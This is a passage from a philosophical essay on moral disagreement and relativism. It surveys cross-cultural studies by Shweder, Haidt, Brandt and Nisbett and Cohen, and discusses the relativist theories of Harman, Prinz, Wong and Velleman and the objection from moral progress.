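But the feeling isn't quite moral horror either, because Huck does not think that betraying Jim would be wrong. His moral horror follows the code, as when he is appalled to hear Jim say that he will steal his own children out of slavery if he cannot buy them. Some readers think Huck is torn between two moralities, one of which he can't put into words. On that reading, his sickness at betraying Jim comes closer to horror. The case illustrates that the feelings from which horror develops can come from sources other than a code. But Huck is an invented character,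 so the example's value depends on how well Twain understood people.

Bennett's other examples are real people. Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps, told SS generals that it was their glory to have seen hundreds of corpses lying together and remained "decent fellows". He acted on his principles, but suffered from nausea and stomach convulsions that his physician blamed on a divided mind. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century New England theologian, apparently felt no such conflict. He wrote that the saints in heaven would rejoice to see the damned in torment. The English poet Wilfred Owen began the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, and Bennett thinks that his experiences there made him almost a pacifist, though Bennett admits that he can't document the change in detail. If Bennett is right, Owen's revulsion changed his principles, and it became moral horror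 in the full sense once Owen thought that what revolted him was wrong.

Bennett does not think people should always follow their feelings. A mother who gives in to her sick child's terror and keeps the doctor away may be acting wrongly. But his examples suggest a problem with using interviews to learn what horrifies people. Huck would have told an interviewer that helping a slave escape was theft. The interviewer would have learned the moral code of rural Missouri but would not have guessed what Huck could or could not bring himself to do.

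### Bhubaneswar and Chicago

*Culture and Moral Development* (Shweder, Mahapatra and Miller, 1987) compared Bhubaneswar, an orthodox Hindu temple town in eastern India, with Hyde Park, the neighbourhood around the University of Chicago. The researchers interviewed adults and children aged five to thirteen, from Brahman and "Untouchable" families in India and from Christian and Jewish families in Chicago. They asked about 39 acts and ranked them by how serious the interviewees thought they were.

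The Americans and the Indians both condemned a man who walked up to a sleeping dog and kicked it. They disagreed about an eldest son who had a haircut and ate chicken the day after his father died. The Americans saw nothing wrong with it, but the Indians thought it very serious, and Brahman children of eight to ten considered it the worst of all 39 acts. The groups disagreed in the same way about a widow who ate fish two or three times a week. The Americans condemned other acts, such as a husband beating his wife black and blue for going to the cinema alone after he had warned her not to, which the Indians on the whole found acceptable.

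Shweder and his colleagues tested Turiel's theory that people in every culture treat a rule as moral when it concerns harm, injustice or rights, and treat other rules as conventions. Turiel distinguishes the two by asking whether an act would still be wrong in another country, or if the authorities allowed it. A boy who ignores his school's uniform rule, for example, has done wrong only because his school has the rule. In Bhubaneswar, however, people gave the "moral" answers about food and clothing too, and hardly seemed to regard anything as mere convention.

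Turiel, Killen and Helwig replied that the Indians did see harm in these acts. They believed that if the son ate chicken, his father's soul would not receive salvation. They also believed that fish was a "hot" food that arouses desire, so a widow who ate it might have sex and offend her dead husband's spirit. The two groups were therefore judging different acts, even though they heard the same sentence about the widow. This is a good objection to treating every difference in the ranking as a moral difference. It is less convincing for the beaten wife, because nobody in either place can have doubted that the beating hurt her.

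The two neighbourhoods also differ in religion, wealth and schooling, and neither is typical of its country. The study shows how far apart two groups can be, but we can't use it to measure how much India differs from the United States.

### Harmless acts in Brazil and the United States

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) tried to avoid Turiel's objection by using stories in which nobody gets hurt. In one, a family eats its pet dog after a car kills it. In the others, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans her bathroom with the pieces, a son breaks a promise to his dying mother to visit her grave every week, a brother and sister kiss passionately in secret, and a man has sex with a dead chicken before cooking and eating it. For comparison, they added a story about a girl who pushes a boy off a swing and hurts him.

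They interviewed 360 people in Philadelphia, in Porto Alegre in the prosperous south of Brazil, and in Recife in the poor north-east. Each city supplied 30 university students, 30 poorer adults of about the same age, and 30 children from each class. The children did not hear the chicken story. The questions included whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the interviewee, and whether someone should stop or punish it. The researchers also asked people to imagine that the act was common in one country and unknown in another, and to say whether both customs were acceptable or one was wrong. The table gives the percentage of adults who said one was wrong.

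| Story | Recife, poorer | Recife, students | Porto Alegre, poorer | Porto Alegre, students | Philadelphia, poorer | Philadelphia, students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a child off a swing | 83 | 50 | 87 | 60 | 87 | 67 |
| Sex with a dead chicken | 87 | 43 | 87 | 57 | 87 | 23 |
| Brother and sister kissing | 67 | 20 | 53 | 33 | 80 | 17 |
| Breaking a deathbed promise | 87 | 28 | 53 | 23 | 40 | 20 |
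| Eating the family dog | 60 | 13 | 60 | 17 | 57 | 7 |
| Using the flag as a rag | 50 | 24 | 67 | 13 | 50 | 3 |

Among adults, class made much more difference than city. On average, poorer adults in Philadelphia thought 63% of the five harmless acts were wrong everywhere, and those in Recife thought 70% were. The figure for students at the nearby University of Pennsylvania was 14%. In Philadelphia all the students were white and all the poorer adults black, so race might explain some of the gap. But everyone interviewed in Porto Alegre was white, and the corresponding figures there were 64% and 29%. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of descriptive relativism complain that anthropologists have portrayed cultures as uniform and separate. These results support the critics on that point by showing that much moral disagreement can exist within a single city, but they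 don't show that there is less disagreement overall.

The students in Philadelphia said that 65% of the harmless acts would bother them, a higher figure than for students in either Brazilian city, yet they called only 14% of the acts wrong everywhere. Either they felt disgust without moral horror, or they felt horror and overruled it. In the groups that mostly condemned the acts, whether a person would be bothered matched their moral judgment in 70% of cases, while whether they saw a victim matched it in 56%. In the mostly permissive groups, seeing a victim was the better predictor, by 66% to 55%.

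A majority of adults thought that the kissing might hurt someone, usually the siblings themselves or their parents. Haidt and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the answers of people who had called an act both harmless and offensive, and the difference between classes remained. Defenders of Turiel object, more persuasively, that the interviewers never asked whether the acts would be wrong if the authorities permitted them, and that the question about punishment is a poor test of morality because people punish breaches of convention too. In 2016 and 2020, the psychologist Renatas Berniūnas and his colleagues used questions closer to Turiel's, with stories about eating a pet dog and defecating in a Buddhist temple. People still gave "moral" answers about many acts that they considered harmless. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the dispute as unsettled.

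The children's answers show another limit of these questions. Before each interview, the researchers told the child that some foreign customs are fine and that others, such as slavery, are bad. They did not begin until the child agreed, which almost all did at the first try. Even so, the poorer children of Recife thought 93% of the harmless acts wrong everywhere, and 87% of these children said the same about a boy who goes to school without his uniform. The missing uniform probably did not horrify them, so calling an act wrong in every country can reflect strictness about rules as much as strong feeling.

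### Cruelty, accidents and insults

People also differ over acts that do have a victim. The American philosopher Richard Brandt, who did fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona, reported in *Hopi Ethics* (1954) that Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Hopi adults did not object, though many white Americans would have found it cruel. Brandt looked for a factual belief that could explain the difference, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but found none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021), he concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in their basic moral attitudes.

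A fieldworker can ask follow-up questions and watch what people do, which the interviewers in Brazil could not do. But Brandt's conclusion depends on his not having found a belief, and people may hold a belief without mentioning it to a visitor. Moody-Adams doubts that such fieldwork can show that the two sides understood the act in the same way.

Clark Barrett and colleagues (2016), in *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*, studied how much people's moral judgments depend on whether someone meant to do wrong. They told 322 people in ten societies stories about theft, injury, poisoning and breaking a food taboo, with versions in which the person acted deliberately and versions in which it was an accident. Eight were small societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or farmers, and the other two were Los Angeles and a village in Ukraine.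 People everywhere took intentions into account to some degree, but much more so in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village than on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. So two societies can agree that poisoning is terrible but disagree about whether someone who did it by mistake is a terrible person. Because the study included only about thirty people per society, it is better evidence that such differences exist than of their exact size.

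Attitudes to violence can differ within one country. Some kinds of violence are more common among white people in the American South than in the North. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen attribute this to a "culture of honor" that permits a harsh response even to a minor insult. Many settlers in the South were descended from herders, in Scotland for example, among whom a man with a reputation for violent revenge was less likely to have his cattle stolen. If this is right, people in one region may see self-respect in violence that people in another find brutal.

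### What almost everyone praises

The strongest evidence of agreement comes from written records. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for passages that evaluate seven kinds of behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting other people's possessions. In 961 of 962 observations, people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception was on Chuuk in Micronesia, where a man who openly took other people's things could win admiration for showing that he wasn't afraid of them. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and they were about equally common in every region of the world.

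Anthropologists had chosen these 60 societies to be fairly independent of one another, so their agreement is harder to explain by copying than agreement among modern states. In 2024 Mark Alfano, Marc Cheong and Curry extended the search to 256 societies, using software that counts words connected with each of the seven values, and again found most of the values in most societies. A word count is weaker evidence than a careful reading because it shows that a topic comes up in descriptions of a people's morals, but not exactly what they think about it.

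Both studies depend on what anthropologists, mostly outsiders, chose to write down. If an account of some society doesn't mention bravery, we can't infer that its members were indifferent to it. The records also don't show what people do when two of the values conflict, such as when loyalty to a brother requires defying a chief.

A more serious limitation is that the seven values are very general. A researcher who coded Herodotus's story this way would count both the Greeks, who burned their dead fathers, and the Callatiae, who ate theirs, as honouring their kin, and would not record the horror each felt at the other's custom. The British philosopher Philippa Foot argued that moral concepts have shared criteria, so not just anything could count as courage. Her critics answer that if "courage" means facing difficulty for something good, warriors and pacifists both value it but admire different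 acts. If it means facing death in battle, they agree about what it is, but pacifists don't value it.

Other proposed universals have the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions versions of the Golden Rule in Confucian and Buddhist texts, and prohibitions on lying, stealing and killing in many otherwise different societies. Some philosophers infer that all peoples share a minimal morality. But a society can forbid killing in general and still allow the killing of heretics, unwanted infants or enemies. Even slavery is compatible with all seven of Curry's values. Huck's conscience tells him to respect Miss Watson's property and not to repay her badly. Nearly every society in the sample would have recognised both rules.

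### The horrors that vary most and least

Horror at how other people eat, dress, mourn or treat their symbols seems to vary most across cultures. In Haidt's twelve groups, the share who thought it wrong everywhere to eat the family dog ranged from 7% to 97%, and the share who thought the same of using the flag as a rag ranged from 3% to 87%. The widow's fish and the son's haircut are further examples. Haidt and colleagues note that all human cultures have food and sexual taboos, so people everywhere may feel this kind of horror, though at different things. Sexual acts without a victim are harder to classify. The poorer adults in all three cities, and the students in both Brazilian ones, called sex with a dead chicken wrong everywhere about as often as pushing a child off a swing. Among adults, only the Philadelphia students clearly judged the two acts differently, with 23% calling the sex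 wrong everywhere and 67% the push.

Horror at hurting someone harmless for no good reason seems to vary least. In all twelve groups, a majority wanted the girl on the swing stopped or punished, and at least half said her act was wrong everywhere. This was true of no other character. Brahmans and Chicagoans also agreed that the man who kicked the dog did wrong. But the case of the Hopi children's birds gives reason to doubt that this horror extends to animals in general, and nobody has shown that it extends to strangers and enemies.

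Cultures disagree more about violence when the people who commit it think they have a reason. The husband in Shweder's story was punishing disobedience, and a Southerner who hits a man for an insult is defending his reputation. Defenders of slavery and judicial torture also thought they had reasons. A slaveholder could appeal to his property rights, and a judge who ordered torture could say that he needed a confession.

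## The argument from moral difference to relativism

If a judge tortured suspects because he believed that torture produced true confessions, evidence of false ones might have changed his mind. Relativists think that many moral differences go deeper than this and would remain even if both sides knew the facts and made no mistakes in reasoning. Their argument has four steps:

1. Societies differ deeply in their moral judgments.
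2. Many of these differences would survive full information and clear reasoning.
3. The best explanation of such differences is that no single moral standard is correct.
4. So moral judgments are true or false only relative to the standards of some group.

Surveys and fieldwork support the first step fairly well for food, mourning and honour, and less well for hurting someone for no reason. The other three steps are harder to defend.

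### Why Mackie was not a relativist

The Australian philosopher J. L. Mackie published the best-known modern version of the argument in 1977, but he did not conclude that relativism is true. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he knew that disagreement alone proves little, because scientists disagree too. But he thought that scientists disagree for lack of evidence, whereas moral codes differ because people live differently. In his example, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse. Mackie found this explanation more plausible than the idea that all societies perceive objective values, most of them badly. He concluded that there are no objective values. He also thought that people claim to describe such values when they make moral judgments, so he held that those judgments are false, a view called error theory.

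To get from the third step to the fourth, a relativist needs the further premise that moral judgments, like judgments about motion and unlike accusations of witchcraft, can be true even if no standard is privileged. If a passenger on a train says that her suitcase is at rest and a man on the platform says that it is moving, both are right, because motion is relative to a frame of reference. But if two villages disagree about which of their neighbours are witches, and there are no witches, both villages are wrong. It would be odd to say that Agnes is a witch relative to one village but not the other.

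The American philosopher Gilbert Harman explicitly compares morality to motion. In *Styles of Moral Relativism*, Fricker quotes Stephen Darwall's good objection that people who accept a moral norm think breaking it is simply wrong, not just wrong by that norm. A passenger who judges motion relative to a train has no such commitment to the train's frame of reference. This favours Mackie, because it suggests that people who make moral judgments mean to claim more than relative truth.

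The third step also has a gap. Mackie's explanation of monogamy is compatible with moral facts, since people could approve of monogamy out of habit even if it were objectively right. Ruling out moral facts requires the further assumption that, if such facts existed, informed and careful people would mostly come to agree about them. A realist could deny this and say that moral facts may be permanently hidden from us, but few want to. The realist Russ Shafer-Landau describes the result as "a logically coherent position that contains about zero appeal". Most realists instead attack the second step and argue that informed and careful people would agree about most things.

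### Three ways to explain a disagreement away

A defusing explanation traces a moral disagreement to something other than a difference in basic moral standards. One kind appeals to differences in circumstances. In a country where war has killed most of the young men, polygamy may keep widows from starving, while in another it may only serve the vanity of the rich. Someone who approves of it in the first country and condemns it in the second is applying the same standard to different circumstances, which is not relativism.

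Another explanation for moral disagreement is that people hold different factual beliefs. People who disagree about the death penalty often disagree about whether it deters murder. The beliefs can also be religious. The Hindu interviewees thought that a son who ate chicken too soon after his father's death would prevent his father's soul from being saved. Richard Boyd, a naturalist realist, thinks agreement about non-moral facts would remove almost all disagreement about ordinary moral questions.

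The last kind appeals to bias. Rich and poor people may disagree about taxes because each side wants the money. More people have a stake in moral questions than in the age of rocks, so self-interest might also explain why ethics is more contentious than geology. But each side can usually suspect the other of self-interest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to establish empirically that self-interest is the source of a given dispute.

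Even the story of Darius may not be a case of fundamental disagreement. The Greeks and the Callatiae could both have believed that a son should give his dead father whatever rites his people consider honourable. Someone who held this principle would have been horrified if asked to treat his own father's body as the other people did. Herodotus does not report that either people thought the other wrong to follow its own custom.

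### Honour and violence

In 2008 the philosophers John Doris and Alexandra Plakias suggested that these explanations could not remove the disagreement between white Americans in the North and South over violence in defence of honour, which Nisbett and Cohen trace to herding. Doris and Stephen Stich make the same case in *As a Matter of Fact*. They report that white men in the South are much more likely than those elsewhere to be involved in killings that begin with an argument, but no more likely to be involved in those that happen during a robbery or another felony.

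Surveys show a similar pattern. *Insult, Aggression, and the Southern Culture of Honor* (Cohen, Nisbett and colleagues, 1996) reports that white southern men were no more likely than northerners to endorse violence in general. But they were more likely to approve of a man who punched a drunken stranger for bumping into him and his wife, and to say that someone who failed to fight back was "not much of a man".

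Nisbett and Cohen also sent hundreds of employers a letter from an invented job applicant with a criminal record. In one version he had killed a man who boasted in a bar of sleeping with his fiancée and challenged him to step outside. In the other he had stolen cars when his family needed money. Among the 112 employers who replied, southerners were more sympathetic than northerners to the killer, but not to the thief. One southern employer called the killing "just an unfortunate incident that shouldn't be held against you".

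The most famous evidence comes from three laboratory experiments by Cohen and colleagues, with white male students at the University of Michigan who had grown up in the North or the South. As a student walked down a narrow corridor, a man working at a filing cabinet bumped him with his shoulder and called him an "asshole". Other students walked down the corridor without being insulted. In one experiment, testosterone rose by 12% in insulted southerners, 6% in insulted northerners and 4% in students from either region who weren't insulted. In another, a large man then walked straight at the student. Southerners normally stepped aside when he was about nine feet away, but at about three feet if they had just been insulted. Northerners stepped aside at about five feet in either case.

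Replication Index's *Social Psychology Textbook audiT* (2019) criticises how a textbook co-written by Nisbett presents this research. Insulted southerners did not look significantly angrier than insulted northerners, the hormone results were only just statistically significant, and several other measures showed no effect. Cohen and colleagues say those measures did not involve honour, but they did not test whether the positive and null results differed significantly. Some of the regional differences in the letter study were also not significant. The audit calls the corridor test the only clear result and reports no known attempts to replicate the experiments.

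These are serious weaknesses, but they matter less for the philosophical argument than for the psychology. A man can be furious about an insult and still think hitting anyone would be wrong, so a rise in testosterone does not show what he believes about violence. The surveys and letters are more direct evidence of moral judgments, and the disagreement could be real even if nobody reproduced the hormone results.

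Doris and Stich then ask whether the disagreement would remain if both sides were impartial, informed and rational. Bias does not seem to explain it, because southerners would allow other men to defend their honour too, and the employers had nothing to gain by excusing a stranger. The two sides also seem to agree about the facts, since both know that "asshole" is an insult. There is no evidence that southerners reason worse than northerners.

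However, the two sides may disagree about less obvious facts. A southerner may believe that a man who ignores one insult will suffer more of them, and a northerner may doubt it. A realist could also say that violence was sometimes justified when herders had no sheriff to protect them, that it seldom is now, and that southern opinion has not yet adjusted. Doris and Stich reply that southerners might want to keep the values of honour even if they knew how much violence these cause, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who says they would change their minds. But the relativist's second step is also a prediction about what informed people would think, and it needs evidence as much as the realist's does. Doris and Stich call their conclusions tentative.

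The realist David Brink offers another explanation, that most people have not thought hard enough about how their moral beliefs fit together. This may well be true of Michigan undergraduates, but it is less plausible for moral philosophers, who work on this professionally and still divide into utilitarians, Kantians and others. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, answered that people have studied ethics without religious constraints for only a short time, so it is too early to give up on agreement. He may be right, but a realist could give this answer however long the disagreement lasted. A better reply is that philosophers also disagree about free will and the existence of numbers, and few of them conclude that those questions have no true answers.

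Others accept that the honour disagreement is deep but deny that it supports antirealism. Dan Demetriou (2014), in *What Should Realists Say About Honor Cultures?*, rejects the herding theory and describes honour as a system of norms for regulating competitions for prestige. This makes it even more unlike liberal morality than Doris and Plakias supposed, but Demetriou finds its principles plausible in some settings and concludes that there are several sound kinds of moral norm. *The Humean Approach to Moral Diversity* follows the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume in tracing moral differences to shared principles of human nature, and maintains that sceptics have not found a single case that cannot be explained this way. This is a bold claim, and vaguer principles make it easier to defend. A principle such as "Protect your standing among your fellows" covers both the duellist and the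 man who sues for libel, but they would still disagree about whether to defend their standing with violence.

### Can fieldwork or philosophy settle the matter?

Brandt's study of the Hopi is the other standard example of a disagreement that is hard to explain. In some ways it is a better one, because Brandt looked for beliefs that might explain why adults tolerated children's rough play with birds. He reported that his informants did not think animals would be rewarded in an afterlife, and that they even saw animals as closer to human beings than the average white American did. But he warned that fieldwork made it hard to be confident that the difference was one of basic attitudes.

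Moody-Adams thinks that fieldwork cannot establish this. Fricker explains that Moody-Adams objects to the assumption that each society has one integrated moral code for an outsider to discover. Medieval samurai, for example, are said to have tested new swords by trying to cut a random passer-by in half with one stroke. A relativist who called these killings morally acceptable in medieval Japan would be attributing the samurai's view to their victims, who presumably did not approve. Moody-Adams argues that even traditional societies leave some room for criticism of their practices, so the existence of a custom does not show that people endorsed it.

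This is a strong objection to inferring a society's morals from what its most powerful members do. It is weaker against Brandt, who asked about attitudes, although his informants may not have spoken for all Hopi. Dissent within a society also does not make disagreement disappear. If half the Hopi had objected to the children's game, there would have been a disagreement among the Hopi as well as one between some of them and white Americans. But the objection does weaken the relativist's fourth step, which depends on groups having identifiable standards.

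The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued from the nature of translation that deep moral disagreement is impossible. Suppose a translator thinks that a foreign word means "tree", but its speakers use it for things that they say swim, bark and give milk. The translator should conclude that the word does not mean "tree". To interpret people as having beliefs about trees, we have to assume that they agree with us about most things about trees. Davidson thought that the same holds for moral words. We could not discover that a people disagreed with us about nearly all questions of right and wrong, because we would lose our reason to think that they were talking about right and wrong.

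Critics reply that "wrong" may be more like "amusing" than like "tree". We can tell that foreigners find something funny because they laugh at it, even if we don't. We may recognise horror in the same way. Darius's interpreter could convey the horror of the Callatiae because anyone can understand a son's concern for his dead father. Davidson may well be right that translation requires this much agreement. But people who share that concern can still disagree about what a son should do with the body, so Davidson's argument rules out total disagreement without showing that the remaining disagreements are shallow or that reason could resolve them.

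Nobody has shown whether many moral disagreements would survive ideal conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sensibly says that neither side should have to prove its case conclusively, and that the debate is about which outcome is more plausible.

### Four relativist theories

Relativists also have to explain what makes a moral judgment true for one group and false for another. To compare their answers, suppose, going beyond what Herodotus reports, that the Greeks thought it wrong for anyone to eat the dead, that the Callatiae thought it wrong for anyone to burn them, and that learning more facts would not have changed either people's mind.

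Harman thinks that telling someone he morally ought to do something implies that he has a reason that can move him to do it. Rationality alone does not give people such reasons, so they probably get them from agreements with others, mostly implicit, about how to behave. A Greek can tell another Greek that he ought not to eat his father, because both are parties to the Greek agreement. He cannot say this of a Callatian, who is not a party to it. He can still call it terrible that people eat their dead, much as he might call a flood terrible.

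Harman uses the idea of agreement to explain why most people consider the duty not to harm others stronger than the duty to help them. On his account, morality is a bargain between people with unequal power, and this ranking suits the rich. But if the bargain arose that way, it is unclear why the poor should feel bound by it. Harman also accepts that if Hitler had no reason to refrain, we cannot say that it was morally wrong of him to act as he did, only that the Holocaust ought not to have happened. Fricker calls this absurd. She suggests asking whether the relevant moral ideas were available in a person's society, not whether he was moved by them, and by that test Hitler can plainly be judged. Her test would be an improvement, but it gives up the link to the individual's own motives that led Harman to relativism.

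Jesse Prinz bases relativism on feelings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that an act is wrong if and only if some observer has a sentiment of disapproval toward it, and that the truth of a moral judgment depends on the sentiments of the person making it. On this view, a Greek who is horrified by eating the dead speaks truly when he says it is wrong, and so does a Callatian who is horrified by burning the dead and says that is wrong. Their horror helps make their judgments true, whereas a realist would treat it as at most evidence that they are true.

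Prinz's theory fits the story well, but many people distinguish what disturbs them from what they think is wrong. The Philadelphia students in Haidt's study said that most of the harmless acts would bother them but called few of them wrong everywhere. Prinz could answer that the students felt disgust without disapproval, but he would then need a way to tell the two apart that does not rely on what people judge to be wrong. His view also makes moral truth depend on individuals more than on groups. If one Greek did not disapprove of the Callatian custom, it would be false for him to call it wrong, whatever other Greeks felt.

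David Wong holds that more than one morality is true, but not all are. Moralities exist to help people cooperate and to help individuals flourish, and human nature limits which ones can do this. For example, any adequate morality must include some norm of returning good for good, because people are partly selfish and will not cooperate for long without one. An adequate morality must also be justifiable to everyone who lives under it, without relying on falsehoods. Within these limits, societies may rank shared values differently, with some putting family and community first and others individual rights.

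Both funeral customs would probably pass Wong's tests, so each could be right for the people who practise it. The samurai's sword-testing would fail, since nobody could justify it to the passer-by. Wong's theory is more attractive than the others because it can rule out such practices. But Fricker points out that much of this ability comes from the requirement of justification. Nineteenth-century Britain functioned while denying women the vote, so that denial might have passed a test of social cooperation alone. Requiring a justification that women could accept gives a better answer, but this requirement is a strong liberal principle and does not follow from the need to cooperate. A society that rejected it could ask why its morality has to meet a standard it does not share.

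J. David Velleman thinks that communities differ even in which kinds of action their members can perform. A person can vote, propose marriage or declare bankruptcy only where people have constructed such actions and recognise them. People's reasons also depend on their community, because reasons come from a need to make sense to one another. On this view, the Greeks and the Callatiae were not judging the same act. Among the Callatiae, eating a father's body was a way of honouring him. No such action existed in Greece, so a Greek who ate his father would have been desecrating a corpse.

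Like Velleman, Turiel holds that people from different cultures can be judging different acts when they seem to disagree about the same one. In his defence of universal morality, he argues this about Indians and Americans who heard the same story about a widow eating fish. Turiel concluded that the moral disagreement was smaller than it looked, whereas Velleman concludes that moralities are valid only locally, because there is no neutral description of the acts by which to compare them. But the Callatiae seem to have understood well enough what Darius was proposing. If people can learn one another's kinds of action, they may also be able to ask which are worth having.

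### Objections to relativism

Philosophers disagree about relativism as persistently as societies disagree about morals. If persistent disagreement shows that there is no objective truth about morality, it seems to show the same about relativism. A thoroughgoing relativist can reply that relativism is true only within some ways of thinking about ethics. That is consistent, but it gives a realist no reason to adopt one of those ways of thinking. Most relativists, including Harman, Prinz and Wong, treat morality as a special case and accept objective truth in the natural sciences. They can say that relativism is a theory about morality, not a moral judgment, and that evidence and argument could settle whether it is true even though they cannot settle some moral disputes. This answer is also consistent, but evidence and argument have not yet settled the dispute over relativism.

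Another objection is that relativism implies that people from different cultures do not really disagree about morality. If a Greek means that eating the dead is wrong by Greek standards, and a Callatian means that it is permitted by Callatian standards, both can be right, just as two people in different towns can both be right when they report different weather. But relativists base their argument on the fact that such people disagree.

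One answer is that people can disagree in attitude as well as in belief. If one person wants a window open and another wants it shut, they are in conflict even if neither has said anything false. This answer applies to the Greeks and Callatiae if each people objects to the other's funerals, and not only to being asked to copy them. Other relativists say that one side affirms the same claim that the other denies, but that the claim's truth depends on the standards of whoever is assessing it. Anyone judging the dispute will then find at most one side right, although another judge may choose the other side. A relativist can also concede that ordinary people think they are arguing about an absolute truth, and say that they should give up that belief.

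Researchers have tested whether ordinary people think moral questions have a single right answer. They typically describe two people who disagree about a moral question and ask whether at least one of them must be mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, whose entry on relativism was revised in June 2026, many people answer that only one can be right, but a significant number do not. People are more likely to insist on a single right answer about robbery than about abortion. They are also more likely to do so when the two parties share a culture than when they come from very different ones. This last result is roughly what a relativist would expect if people tacitly judge by a shared framework, but it may also mean that people are reluctant to call strangers mistaken about circumstances they know little about. Either way, the experiments show only what people assume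 about moral truth, and those assumptions could be wrong.

The hardest practical question for relativists is which group's standards count. Suppose a woman's religion forbids abortion and her country's prevailing morality permits it. If she belongs to both groups, "abortion is wrong" seems to be both true and false for her. There is no neutral way to divide humanity into moral communities, and anyone who tries will often be taking sides. Relativists could let each individual's standards count, but then morality would lose the shared authority that was supposed to make relativism better than treating morality as personal opinion.

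Dissidents raise the same problem. If the majority's moral beliefs are always true for its society, anyone who challenges them is automatically wrong. Relativists can avoid this by basing moral truth on the society's most fundamental standards, or on what its reasonable and well-informed members would accept, so that the majority can be mistaken about its own morality. But if moral truth depends on what reasonable and well-informed people would accept, it is hard to see why only members of the society should count. If all such people count, the theory is no longer clearly relativist.

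Difficulties like these have led philosophers on both sides to mixed positions, including Wong's. Philippa Foot, starting from the opposite side, also reached a mixed position. She thought that human nature makes some moral claims objectively true, such as that the Nazis' attempt to exterminate the Jews was wrong, but that some other disputes have answers only relative to a society's standards.

A realist can accept almost everything in this picture by saying that it is objectively permissible either to burn the dead or to eat them. The realist would then have to say that the Greeks and Callatiae in this example were both wrong to condemn each other, whereas a relativist could say that both condemnations were true.

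## Whether a relativist can speak of moral progress

A relativist can say that the Greeks and the Callatiae each judged truly by their own standards. It is harder to say this about one country at two different times. Most white Virginians accepted slavery in 1750. Most Virginians now abhor it and think that their ancestors were mistaken, not merely that they had different customs.

### The objection

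Against the simplest form of relativism, the objection runs as follows:

1. An act is wrong in a society if and only if the society's prevailing standards forbid it.
2. The prevailing standards of Virginia in 1750 permitted slavery, so slavery was not wrong there then.
3. The prevailing standards of Virginia today forbid slavery, so it is wrong there now.
4. A change of standards is an improvement only if the new standards are better than the old, and there is no standard outside both by which they could be.
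5. So abolition was a change and not an improvement.

Velleman's *Foundations for Moral Relativism* compares "wrong" to "tall". A man may count as tall among the Mbuti but not among the Kikuyu, and we can't say whether he is tall without saying compared with whom. If he moves from the Mbuti to the Kikuyu, he stops being tall even though his height stays the same. On the simplest relativism, slavery became wrong in much the same way, through a change in the standards applied to it rather than in slavery itself.

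The first premise also implies that a Virginian who said in 1750 that slavery was wrong was mistaken by definition, however well she reasoned, and that her claim would become true only once enough people believed it. But reformers usually think that a practice is already wrong and that people should give it up for that reason.

Critics who press this objection often fail to separate several claims. They say that a relativist cannot rank two moral codes, compare another code with her own, condemn a practice that another code permits, or speak of reform and progress. But condemning a practice requires only a standard, and an appraiser relativist has one, because she judges other people by her own standards rather than theirs. She can condemn slavery in Virginia in 1750 without ranking Virginian morality as a whole. She can also compare codes, and hers need not come out best. If she values hospitality,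 she may find that an older code required more of it. She cannot rank two codes without a standard, but neither can anyone else. A realist also judges by a standard, but thinks it is correct for everyone.

Agent relativists have more trouble speaking of moral progress. They have to judge the Virginians of 1750 by the standards of 1750, so they cannot even say that those Virginians acted wrongly.

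Sodoma (2019), in *Moral Relativism and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, says that relativists need to explain how a community's norms can change and to supply a standard by which some changes are for the better. Relativists who picture each community as a harmonious whole have trouble explaining even change, since nobody in such a community would have grounds for objecting to anything. Relativists who allow for conflict within a community can explain change fairly easily, but they find it harder to supply the standard.

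### A society's deeper standards

A relativist might measure moral progress by a society's own standards. If moral truth depends on a society's most basic standards rather than on majority opinion, a reformer can be right even when nearly everyone disagrees with her. When Martin Luther King called the Declaration of Independence a promissory note on which America had defaulted, he was asking Americans to honour a principle they already professed. Honouring it would be progress by their own standards.

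But a society's basic standards might support slavery. Imagine a warrior people who believe above all that the strong should rule and the weak should serve, and who apply this so strictly that their own warriors accept slavery when captured. An opponent of slavery there has no deeper principle to appeal to. A relativist who judges practices by a society's basic standards has to say that the opponent is mistaken. If she won people over, her society would become worse by its original standards but better by its new ones, and the relativist has no way to choose between these verdicts.

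Real societies are seldom so consistent. According to *Styles of Moral Relativism*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that most ancient Greeks saw slavery as necessary to free citizens' way of life and a calamity for anyone enslaved, rather than as just, so the question of its justice hardly came up. A Greek reformer could have appealed to this, because people who already see enslavement as a calamity might come to see it as an injustice. His opponents could have answered that the city's way of life mattered more. Greek morality does not obviously settle which consideration was deeper.

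Powerful people can also influence a society's standards. The philosopher Neil Levy complains that relativism "sides with the strong against the weak", and Fricker adds that the samurai who tested their swords on passers-by may have been powerful enough to keep anyone from developing the habit of calling it murder. In that case, a search for the society's deep standards might find the samurai's standards. Including the victims' standards would help, but then there may be no single set of deep standards for moral truth to depend on.

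### Consistency, accuracy and function

Jesse Prinz ties moral truth to the feelings of the person judging, but he allows that one morality can be better than another by non-moral standards. It may be more consistent, more stable, or based on fewer factual errors. Defences of slavery that relied on false beliefs about race do badly by the standard of accuracy, and people with very different values have reason to want their beliefs to be true.

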